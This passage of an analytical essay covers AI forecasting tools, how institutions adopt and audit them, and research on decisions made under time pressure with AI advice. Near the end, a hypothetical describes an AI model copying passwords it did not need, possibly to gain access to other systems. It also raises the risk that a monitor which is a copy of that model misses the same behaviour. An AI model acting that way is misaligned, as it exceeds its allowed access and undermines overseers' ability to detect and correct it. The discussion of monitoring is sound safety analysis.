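The obvious weakness is that methods that work well for six-month forecasts may work badly for ten-year ones. For example, the rule that large institutions miss their deadlines is very useful for predicting whether the EU will publish a regulation by December, but much less useful for predicting whether the regulation will exist in 2035. Researchers could check for this problem using models with old training cutoffs. They could find out which methods worked best when a model with a 2013 cutoff forecast 2014, then see whether the same methods worked best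 when it forecast 2023. Today's models with old cutoffs are small and probably can't follow different strategies well enough for a convincing test, which is a reason to train larger ones.

### Self-play

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, writing for Forethought, also propose designing self-play loops in advance. If a loop reliably rewarded the truth, people could later turn extra computing power directly into better reasoning. They think models may be able to learn a lot from a good loop before they can invent one, so a design prepared now could be useful for a while.

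Unlike Go, an argument about foreign policy has no rules that determine the winner, so the players might only become more persuasive. Researchers could test a design on questions whose answers they know and the players don't. If further rounds of play make the winning side more confident but not right more often, the design has failed. Success would be encouraging, but the loop might still fail to find the truth on questions that nobody can check.

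### How long scaffolds keep their value

Bosse and colleagues measured the effect of a simple scaffold. For each of 500 questions, an agent wrote three to five narrower ones, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then used those results to answer the original question. For the recycled-plastic regulation, a narrower question might be whether the European Parliament will vote on it by November.

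The scaffold improved Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The researchers repeatedly resampled the questions to test whether this could be due to chance. The scaffold scored better in 94.4% of the resamples, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The research for the narrower questions was also done two days later, which may have helped slightly.

Changing the model made a larger difference. Given the same research, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on the full set of questions and GPT-5, which came out a few months earlier, scored 0.149. A team that updated its scaffold but not its model would soon have fallen behind people who just used the newer model. But the scaffold's gain added to the newer model's gain, so the upgrade had not made the scaffold useless. Metaculus's estimate that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of model progress also suggests that scaffolds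 lose their value gradually.

Some scaffolds produce records that could help train the next model, even if that model no longer needs the scaffold. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a scaffold that records a model's starting probability and each adjustment it makes, so that people can look for mistakes once they know the outcome. They might learn, for example, that a model chooses sensible starting probabilities but overreacts to recent news. Forethought similarly argues that a short-lived scaffold can be worth building if it helps people produce good data faster.

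### Which preparations last longest

Finnveden turns his two reasons for expecting early work to be wasted into criteria for choosing what to build. Lasting work should follow the bitter lesson, relying more on growing computing power than on human knowledge, and avoid anything that richer organisations will build better. By these criteria, the preparations above rank roughly as follows.

| Preparation | Does more computing power make it more useful? | Will industry build it anyway? | What goes out of date |
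|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past-casting tools and models with old cutoffs | Yes | Partly, for finance | Question sets, within a year or two |
| 2. Automated forecasting questions | Yes | Partly, as training data | Individual questions |
| 3. Evaluations of reasoning | Partly, because people still have to design them | Less likely where mistakes don't hurt sales | Tests that models have mastered or memorised |
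| 4. Records of judgement and experiments on people | Only in how people analyse them | Unlikely for most public decisions | Labels aimed at one model's weaknesses |
| 5. Self-play loops | Yes, if they reward the truth | Quite likely, given the incentives to create training data | Designs that AI can improve on |
| 6. Scaffolds | Only a little | Yes | Most of the gain, within about a year |

The order of the first two is debatable. Finnveden singles out automated questions as a good project, though in 2024 he worried that models might not yet be good enough to make it easy. FutureSearch's results largely resolve that worry for questions about events a few months ahead.

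Human records do badly on the first criterion, yet Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden recommend starting on them now. The bitter lesson is mainly a warning against building human methods into a program, and applies less to giving a learning system examples of human judgement or testing it on them. The criteria also leave out lead time. Years after 2027, AI can still write forecasting questions about that year for past-casting, but it can't go back and record the year's discussions. Anyone who gives lead time much weight should put human records near the top, but someone who expects the decision window to open within months should move scaffolds up instead.

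### Funding

The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving helped pay for FutureSearch's question generator and, with Anthropic, supported talkie. The Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit that helps start new organisations, has run a fellowship and a competition on AI for better reasoning.

Coefficient Giving announced its call for proposals in its December 2025 newsletter. It planned to give about \$8–10 million in total, typically in grants of \$100,000 to \$1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. The call covered AI forecasters, automated questions and scenario analysis, fact-checkers, and tests of whether models reason consistently. Coefficient Giving considered the risk that such projects would speed up AI in general, but judged that they would probably do more good than harm, partly because the sums were modest.

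Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer proposals than it had announced, though it would finish reviewing them. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure.

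## Why institutions are slow to adopt and trust new tools

Even a well-tested tool affects no decision until someone with authority uses it. For example, a commerce department that wants AI forecasts to help it decide which countries may buy advanced chips must do a lot of work before relying on them, and most of that work has little to do with AI.

### From a need to a routine

Before a department adopts a new forecasting tool, someone has to admit that its current forecasts are not good enough. The analysts who write them are usually best placed to notice, but they may be reluctant to criticize their own work, which can delay adoption.

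The department then has to buy the tool. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how US agencies do this. The buyer defines what it needs, invites offers, chooses a supplier, and then supervises the work. Ordering commercial software from a catalogue of suppliers that the government has already approved can be faster. A general-purpose chatbot might be in such a catalogue, but a forecasting system built around the department's own data would probably need a new contract.

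Agencies often lack the expertise to judge suppliers' offers. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covered the audit, notes that officials had limited access to data scientists who could evaluate proposals. New buyers also can't learn much from other agencies' mistakes. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to share what they learned from buying AI, but a year later GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined was systematically collecting those lessons.

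Security and data requirements can also slow adoption. The tool's forecasts would be much better if it could read licence applications and intelligence reports, but it would then have to run on a secure network, and someone would have to decide which staff may see which answers. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials at 10 of 12 agencies said that existing federal policy, for example on data privacy, could hinder adoption of generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content). If the tool could affect people's privacy or their access to certain benefits, the agency may also have to complete an impact assessment before using it.

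Staff have to learn to turn a vague worry into a precise question and to recognise where a forecasting tool is weak. Somebody also has to make forecasts routine, for instance by requiring one in every memo on a chip export. Even then, a forecast matters only if the official who signs the export licence trusts it enough to change her mind.

### How long the steps take

GAO's figures show how many projects are at each step, not how long each step takes. In 2024, 11 agencies listed 282 generative AI projects. Of these, 84 had only a written statement of the need, and agencies were still buying or developing another 75. The other 123 were in testing, in use or retired.

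So 56% of the projects had not yet reached testing, but most were newly listed. The same agencies had listed only 32 generative AI projects a year earlier, so at least 91 must have gone from unlisted to testing, use or retirement within about a year. Some may have existed before they were listed, but this is still much faster than people usually expect of government. The speed is probably due to what the projects were for. About three-fifths supported internal work such as improving written documents, finding information and tracking programmes, where mistakes are easy to notice and do little harm.

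Federal rules on AI can change while a project is still under way. The White House budget office issued guidance on managing AI in March 2024 and on buying it in September 2024, then replaced both in April 2025, after thirteen and seven months respectively. A standard contract clause for AI arrived only at the end of September 2026, almost a year and a half after the new guidance. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that people who had commented on the clause earlier were relieved to have it but still worried about how it would work in practice.

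Agencies can also save time by skimping on checks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the US Department of Defense, describes a new strategy that puts speed first. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office chosen in 2022 to oversee responsible use had filled three of its ten posts that month. That is one person for every 126 uses. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Such an agency could adopt a reasoning tool quickly, but few people would be checking whether it should.

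### A forecasting market that analysts rarely cited

The best evidence on reasoning tools in particular comes from structured forecasting, in which people answer precise questions with probabilities and are scored later. US intelligence agencies spent a decade on it but hardly used the results. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) examined why in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*.

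In 2010 the agencies opened a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, on their classified network. If a contract that pays \$1 trades at \$0.60, traders collectively give the event about a 60% chance. The agencies used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts.

From 2010 to 2015, the agencies' research arm, IARPA, also paid for a tournament called ACE. Teams of researchers competed to extract the best forecasts from polls, in which people state a probability. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained volunteers to avoid common biases, put them in teams, and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters. According to Samotin and colleagues, the project's forecasts were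 more accurate than the market's, which were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports.

One official estimated that analysts cited the market in just 10 to 20 finished reports while it was running. None of the 25 people interviewed knew of any attempt to put the polls' results into a finished report. The agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training material to analysts, so part of the method spread.

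The market also never had a permanent host agency. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research mission. Funding ran out in 2020.

Analysts had more reason to ignore the market than this history suggests, because the evidence that it beat their reports is disputed. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted the same questions on the market. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five outside analysts estimated the probabilities that the words implied. The market was significantly more accurate, but that result depends on the five analysts' estimates, which they made after stating their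 own forecasts on the same questions. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, disputed the conclusion. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns intelligence agencies to be wary of prediction markets and likens the markets to fortune-tellers.

### Competing explanations

Samotin and colleagues tested five explanations against interviews they held between June 2021 and May 2022. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether AI forecasting would have the same problem.

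| Explanation | Interviewees who raised it | What they described | Would AI forecasting avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers and office politics | 60% | No office had to run the market, and analysts gained nothing by citing it | Mostly not |
| Little interest from decision-makers | 56% | Probabilities came without reasons and rarely bore on a choice | Partly, because AI can give reasons and answer an official's own question |
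| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% | Some analysts did not know that the forecasts had any value | Yes, if agencies publish scores |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try it | Yes |
| Opaque methods | 8% | People distrusted a number when they could not see how the crowd reached it | Unclear, since an AI's explanation may not match how it reached its answer |

These percentages are rough. The researchers mostly inferred the obstacles from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting projects permanent, and one answer could count towards several explanations. Everyone they interviewed already knew about the forecasting projects, so the 48% may understate how many analysts had never heard of them.

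The explanations call for different remedies. Publishing the market's accuracy scores might have been enough if analysts didn't know it was accurate, but could have made things worse if the problem was office politics. One interviewee suspected that middle managers feared a record of their own mistakes, and another pointed out that a market gives a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior one's. Others blamed the lack of a single owner responsible for the market.

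Many interviewees wanted a senior champion, such as an under-secretary who controls a budget and asks to see the crowd's forecast. One thought that putting some of the forecasts in the president's daily intelligence briefing would make other offices want to use them. Samotin and colleagues conclude that interest from senior officials is the most important factor, because it would give analysts a career reason to use the forecasts. Sixty percent of interviewees also favored requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement. Opponents expected people to treat the requirement as a formality.

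Some officials thought they didn't need better probabilities. One argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another complained that the projects made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Officials are more likely to care about conditional forecasts, such as how a rival's chip production would change if the department approved a sale. Alexander reports that companies already offer these, but the experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse at them than top human forecasters. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

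### Whether AI forecasting will spread more easily

In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden gives two reasons to expect AI forecasting to spread more easily than human forecasting has: people already measure AI with numbers, and its growing advantages will give organisations strong incentives to switch.

The first reason is a good answer to doubts about accuracy. It may also reduce analysts' fear of being scored, since a low score for a program doesn't hurt anyone's career, but only until someone compares the program's scores with the analysts' own.

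The second reason applies better to companies than to governments. An investment firm that ignores better forecasts loses money to firms that use them, but an intelligence agency may ignore them for years without visible loss, and when it does fail, the failure may have many other possible causes. One interviewee thought agencies look for new sources only after a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001. Finnveden expects friction with governments and would improve the tools elsewhere before offering them to officials, though he holds this view weakly. He would like AI companies to start such efforts internally, where developers can work closely with users.

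AI also removes a practical obstacle. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. But if the interviews are accurate, effort was a minor obstacle. Samotin and colleagues caution that more people might have complained about how hard the market was to use if more had used it.

Officials who get their forecasts from AI may lose the benefits of working them out with other people. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the economist Tim Harford points out that a good scenario exercise is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together. Research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An official who reads a forecast off a screen without having argued over it has to take it on trust,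 because they don't know what it is based on.

### How long a track record takes

A new tool can earn institutions' trust with a good track record, but building one takes longer than people might expect. The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better.

Let the department run the tool beside its own analysts and subtract one Brier score from the other on every question. Assume that the tool is really better by 0.02 on average, which was about the gap between superforecasters and the best AI model on ForecastBench in October 2025. Assume also that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, because luck favours one side or the other on any single question. The department wants only a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The number of independent questions it needs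 is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 785.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. If 50 questions resolve each month, the test takes about 16 months. AI had probably closed the 0.02 gap on ForecastBench by July 2026, nine months after it was measured. By the time the department finished its test, the result might no longer describe the tools on sale.

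Small advantages are very hard to establish because halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of questions required. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 3,140 questions. With 99 questions, the number in Stastny and Lehner's study, a department could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.056 or more. Claims of "parity" between AI and skilled forecasters therefore need careful reading. As de Neufville notes, the word means only that the two are statistically indistinguishable. In a small enough test, that could be true of two forecasters who differ a lot.

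Related questions make the wait longer. A forecaster who misjudges a trade dispute will probably get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions about the same dispute provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. If questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the department needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many questions. That is about 2,900 questions, or a wait of almost five years.

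A long enough record on rare crises would take too long to build. A department that faces two serious crises a year and can score five questions about each would need about 78 years to reach 785 questions, even if it treats them all as independent. The Brier score, where lower is better, also barely distinguishes a forecaster who takes a rare danger seriously from one who ignores it. When an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.0100 on average, and one who correctly says 1% scores 0.0099.

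A supplier could speed this up by using automatically generated questions, like FutureSearch's, to build a general record within a few months, although accuracy on recycled plastic may be a poor guide to accuracy on chip exports. Upgrades may also be easier to test than the first version. Two versions of the same tool usually give similar forecasts, so the gap between their scores varies less from question to question. If the standard deviation of that gap falls to 0.1, about 196 questions are enough, or four months' worth. A department could therefore approve a tool once and run a shorter test whenever the supplier changes the model.

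### Chatbots did not wait for approval

Institutional delays did not keep about a billion people from using chatbots every week by December 2025, three years after the tools became widely available. An individual can go through most of the department's steps in an afternoon. She notices she needs help, opens a website, learns by trying things and decides for herself how much to trust the answers.

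An official waiting for an approved tool can still ask a public chatbot about a treaty on her own phone. It is hard to establish how common this is, because the official inventories cover agencies' projects, not private use, and people who are breaking a rule have a reason to keep quiet. The White House budget office evidently saw a need for rules, since its April 2025 guidance requires every agency to write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI.

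Institutions adopt tools slowly when doing so requires confidential data, a budget or a formal change in who advises whom, but adoption is fast when one person can decide alone. An official may not lose much accuracy by using an ordinary chatbot instead of a specialised forecasting system, since Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind.

But informal use leaves out much of what would make the tool valuable to an institution. The chatbot has no access to the department's confidential information unless the official leaks it. Nobody records the forecasts, so no track record builds up. Colleagues who read her memo don't know she used AI, so they can't check what it contributed.

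Informal use may still shorten the later steps, since people who use chatbots every day need less training and are easier to persuade. Forethought recommends removing such obstacles early, for instance by giving a tool a trusted brand or preparing key institutions to adopt it quickly. A department that has already approved a chatbot might be able to add forecasting to it without going through procurement again, which would make forecasting easier to introduce through the chatbot than as a separate product.

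### Agreeing on a method before seeing its answers

A political reason to start early is Finnveden's "veil of ignorance" argument that people may welcome a new method while they still expect it to confirm their beliefs.

For example, two officials might disagree about whether a chip export ban will slow a rival country, with each 80% sure of being right. The official supported by a trusted forecast would gain 1 unit of influence, and the other would lose 1. Before seeing the forecast, each expects to gain 0.6 units (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1), so both vote to adopt the forecasting tool. Afterwards, the official who lost influence would vote against it.

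The argument fails if people fear embarrassment much more than they value being proved right. If losing the dispute means losing 5 units instead of 1, each official expects a net loss of 0.2 units (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5), and both refuse a tool they think would probably support them. Intelligence managers may have seen the prediction market this way. They didn't know whose judgement its scores would discredit, but those with established reputations had more to lose than to gain. An agency might reduce the fear by publishing scores for whole offices and keeping individual scores private.

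Anyone can put a disputed question to an AI before deciding whether to support using one to settle it, so people can learn in advance which side the tool is likely to favor. This is harder for questions that nobody has thought to ask yet. For example, a rule adopted in 2027 that every memo on chip exports must include a forecast would cover decisions in 2029 that no one can foresee, so few people would know whether the rule would help or hurt them. Agreeing early on a procedure is therefore more promising than agreeing early to accept a tool's answer in a current dispute.

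### Trust lock-in and open audits

The same reasoning makes early adoption risky. People who commit to a tool before they know what answers it will give also commit before they know how good it is. In their article for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden describe two ways trust lock-in could result. Someone with an agenda could build a tool that looks neutral but steers its users. They think it more likely that a mediocre tool could win users before better ones exist and then keep them, because its owner has a commercial reason to let its answers promote it and disparage its rivals.

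Government procedure would strengthen the effect. Once the commerce department has spent 16 months testing a tool, a better rival has to go through its own purchase, security review and test while staff already use the first tool for every memo. That delay protects the first tool even if it is bad. Harford raises a related worry, that the world's most powerful companies would control the forecasting systems. A company could use that control to influence the events it forecasts.

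Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden's reply, that some tool will be first in any case, is a good answer to anyone who would simply abstain, since the first tool would then come from people who don't worry about lock-in. But it doesn't show that starting earlier is harmless. The first tool to win an agency's trust in 2027 will run on weaker models than one that wins it in 2029, and early campaigners may persuade agencies to commit before there is much competition. Lock-in is a bigger danger with a tool that classifies claims as misinformation than with a forecasting tool. A forecasting tool's scores will show if it falls behind, but people who trust a misinformation tool may also accept its assessment of its critics.

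Their main remedy is open auditing. Outsiders would inspect how a tool works and measure how it behaves, so that people could use evidence to settle disputes about its trustworthiness. Finnveden suggests several tests. Auditors could check whether a tool tells different audiences different things. They could test whether people answer more questions about a topic correctly after discussing it with the AI than before. They could also compare the tool's answers to questions that differ only in how they bear on the developer's interests. For the commerce department, they might ask about an export rule that would hurt the developer and a similar one that would hurt a competitor. If the tool is vaguer about the first rule or relies on different sources for it, the department has a reason to worry.

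Organisations with modest budgets could do much of this. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think that those with good incentives but little computing power might do best to publish evaluations of other people's tools, which could cost less than building tools of their own. The evaluations would also give larger developers a reason to behave well.

Audits would have to be much faster than government oversight usually is. GAO's review of generative AI took 13 months, and its review of AI purchases took 18. At the recent pace of progress, the length of software tasks that models can complete would double three or four times in 13 months. An audit that slow would describe models the department had stopped using, so the tests would need to run automatically on each new version. Among outsiders, only inspectors with security clearance could watch the tool work on classified files, but everyone else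 could test the same model on public questions.

The department can make all this easier by signing a contract that requires access for auditors, notice of every model change, and department ownership of its questions, forecasts and scores. With those records, it could test a rival tool alongside the old one on new questions and switch if the rival did better.

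## How people decide under time pressure, with and without AI advice

An official who consults a forecasting tool every week may still ignore it, or trust it too much, when she has only a few hours to decide. Researchers have studied hurried decisions since at least the 1960s, mostly through case studies and interviews. Experiments that combine a time limit with AI advice are newer, and most use tasks that last seconds or minutes.

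### What a crisis does to judgement

Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defined a crisis as a situation that threatens a group's most important goals, leaves little time to respond and comes as a surprise. He expected the highest officials to take over, skip the usual procedures and rely on loose comparisons with past events, because they would have no time to gather new information. He also expected them to overreact or underreact more than usual. He illustrated these hypotheses with American foreign policy. Margaret Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers*, studied 81 cases and found that policymakers' sense of urgency and surprise helped shape how they decided.

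Preparation can remove the surprise even when the threat and the deadline remain. Hermann called this a "reflexive" situation. People who saw the threat coming have probably made a plan, so they respond even faster than in a crisis and change only the plan's details, which helps if the plan fits the situation. The International Encyclopedia of Peace's *Crisis Management* (2014) replaces surprise with uncertainty in its definition of a crisis. This suits AI better, because a company may expect to see worrying signs from a model and still not know what they mean.

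Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that people, groups and organisations react to a serious threat by taking in less information and giving control to fewer people. Both changes push them towards the response they know best. They based this argument on a review of earlier research, including experiments on stress and conformity. It has been influential, but *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review of later work, still asks which threats make people rigid and under what conditions. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* notes that habitual responses sometimes work well, but often fail against a large and unfamiliar threat.

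The psychologist Gary Klein gave a more favourable account of fast decisions. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at difficult fires. In over 80% of them, the commanders recognised a familiar type of situation and knew from experience what to do. They rarely compared options side by side. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. An expert thinks of one option, imagines how it would play out, and acts on it if it seems workable. The commanders may have remembered their decisions as more instinctive than they were, but researchers have found similar patterns among military officers.

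In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long been more sceptical of intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only when situations follow regular patterns and people have had enough feedback to learn them. Nobody has long experience of suspending dangerous AI models, so a leader's first idea about that is much less reliable than a fire commander's first idea at a house fire.

Groupthink is Irving Janis's term for what happens when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. He compared American foreign policy failures, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, with successes. Critics object that he chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, and laboratory experiments have given little support to his claim that closeness itself leads to bad decisions. In 1987 Janis and two colleagues reported that, across 19 crises, those handled with more careful procedures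 tended to have better outcomes. But the hardest crises may prevent both careful procedures and good outcomes, so this doesn't show that the procedures caused the better outcomes.

### Experiments with AI advice and a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 people to spend 20 minutes solving logic puzzles in which they chose medicines for imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw this advice at once, while others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. Half of the participants saw a clock with a recommended limit of one minute per puzzle. In the accuracy figures below, an inferior medicine counts for half a mark.

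| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a clock | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy with a clock | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle without a clock | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle with a clock | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was flawed, without a clock | – | 41% | 36% |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was flawed, with a clock | – | 59% | 44% |

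Seeing AI advice immediately raised accuracy by 23 percentage points under time pressure and 11 points without it, even though hurried people accepted more flawed advice. Making them answer before seeing the advice reduced how often they accepted flawed advice, but it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and produced no clear gain in overall accuracy. It may have helped the people who relied on the AI most, whose accuracy on hard puzzles was 70% when they had to answer first and 55% when they saw the advice immediately.

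In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues turned time pressure on and off. People who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after it ended.

These participants could check the AI's reasoning against rules on the screen. Leaders often can't do that. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its advice is harder to check.

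In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more common, though it seemed to make them larger.

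This tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies is called automation bias. Earlier experiments disagree about whether time pressure increases it, perhaps because they rushed different parts of the decision. Swaroop and colleagues cite research in which people who had less time to reconsider after seeing AI advice usually relied on it less. A leader who has already made up her mind may therefore ignore good advice that arrives late.

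*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time. The estimate was 25% for people with a little more background and 16% for those with the most.

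Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time and the others 18%, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' training may explain this, but the comparison can't establish that.

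Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But they list 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of 9 conditions ≈ 524). The 45% may therefore include many trials in which participants kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

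An AI's good record can make people less careful about its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

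Live advice can also slow people down. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that 13 family doctors held with simulated patients. Consultations took 10.7% longer when an AI listened and made suggestions, but the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it. Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion also seemed more likely to make the same mistake, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Without the assistant, the doctors could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

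Access to a good model does not guarantee a better decision. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign in doctors' notes that they had adopted the model's assessments.

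### War games with language models

None of these experiments involves an opponent. In a war game, players act as rival leaders and respond to each other's moves, and researchers now give these roles to language models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early example in which five models each ran games between eight simulated countries, which chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Every model escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

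In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Claude's win rate fell from 100% in games without a deadline to 33% in games with one, while GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 75%.

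Each of those percentages comes from only a few games, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. A deadline in the story also doesn't reduce the time a model has to think. The result suggests that a model's advice may depend heavily on how someone describes the time available.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as advisers on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Each scenario had many versions, and the models were asked each version five times with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23% across models. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, so a leader who asked once could easily get advice that the same model would not repeat. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*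 (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

These results don't predict what governments will do with AI. The models faced no consequences, and no leader had to decide whether to take their advice. Jensen's scenarios had no correct answers, so nobody can say whether 23% is too high. Developers have since released stronger models. The inconsistency is the most useful finding for real decisions, because anyone can check for it by asking the same question several times.

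### Six hours to decide

Suppose that at 9 a.m. a company's monitoring system flags three sessions in which an AI model used by staff copied passwords it did not need. The model may have been following a badly written instruction, or it may be trying to gain access to other systems. At 3 p.m., the model will start a large job with access to most of the company's code. The head of research has to decide before then whether to suspend the model's internal use.

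In the first ten minutes, a tool could gather the alerts, list what the model can currently access, show how similar alerts turned out and find the company's plan for such cases. This should all fit on one screen, with facts separated from guesses. The tool's most valuable suggestion might be a step that is easy to reverse, such as changing the passwords and copying the logs to a place the model can't access.

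During the first hour, AI reviewers could search recent transcripts for similar behaviour while engineers read the three original sessions themselves. The head of research should write down her own estimate of the danger before she sees the tool's.

In the remaining five hours, her team could put the same question to several models many times, have one model argue against the option she prefers, and work out which projects a suspension would disrupt. They could also call an outside evaluator. If she decides by two o'clock, engineers have an hour to carry out the decision.

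A false answer would do the most harm if it came early and was reassuring. A false alarm might waste a few hours of work. But if at 9:10 the tool wrongly attributes the problem to a bad instruction, people may stop investigating while the model keeps its access. Even if they continue, the first answer may influence every later judgement. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and that its influence was greater under time pressure.

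Some invented numbers show how a reassuring answer can mislead. Suppose past alerts suggest a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. Suspending it would cost \$2 million, and leaving a dangerous model running would cost \$100 million on average. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 2%, so without more evidence she should suspend. Now suppose the transcript search finds further signs in 80% of dangerous cases and 10% of harmless ones. If it finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to

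(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%,

and she can let the model continue. But if the reviewer is a copy of the suspect model and misses most of the same behaviour, it might find signs in only 20% of dangerous cases. Finding nothing then leaves a 4.5% chance of danger, and she should still suspend. The message on her screen would be the same either way.

### What has to exist before the emergency

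She can interpret that message only if she knows how often the reviewer misses real problems. Staff could find out by planting examples of bad behaviour in old transcripts and counting how many the reviewer catches. Writing realistic examples takes time, so they should do that in advance. The test itself might then take minutes, and 20 examples would usually be enough to tell an 80% detection rate from a 20% one. Staff could repeat the test during the emergency if the reviewer had changed since the last one.

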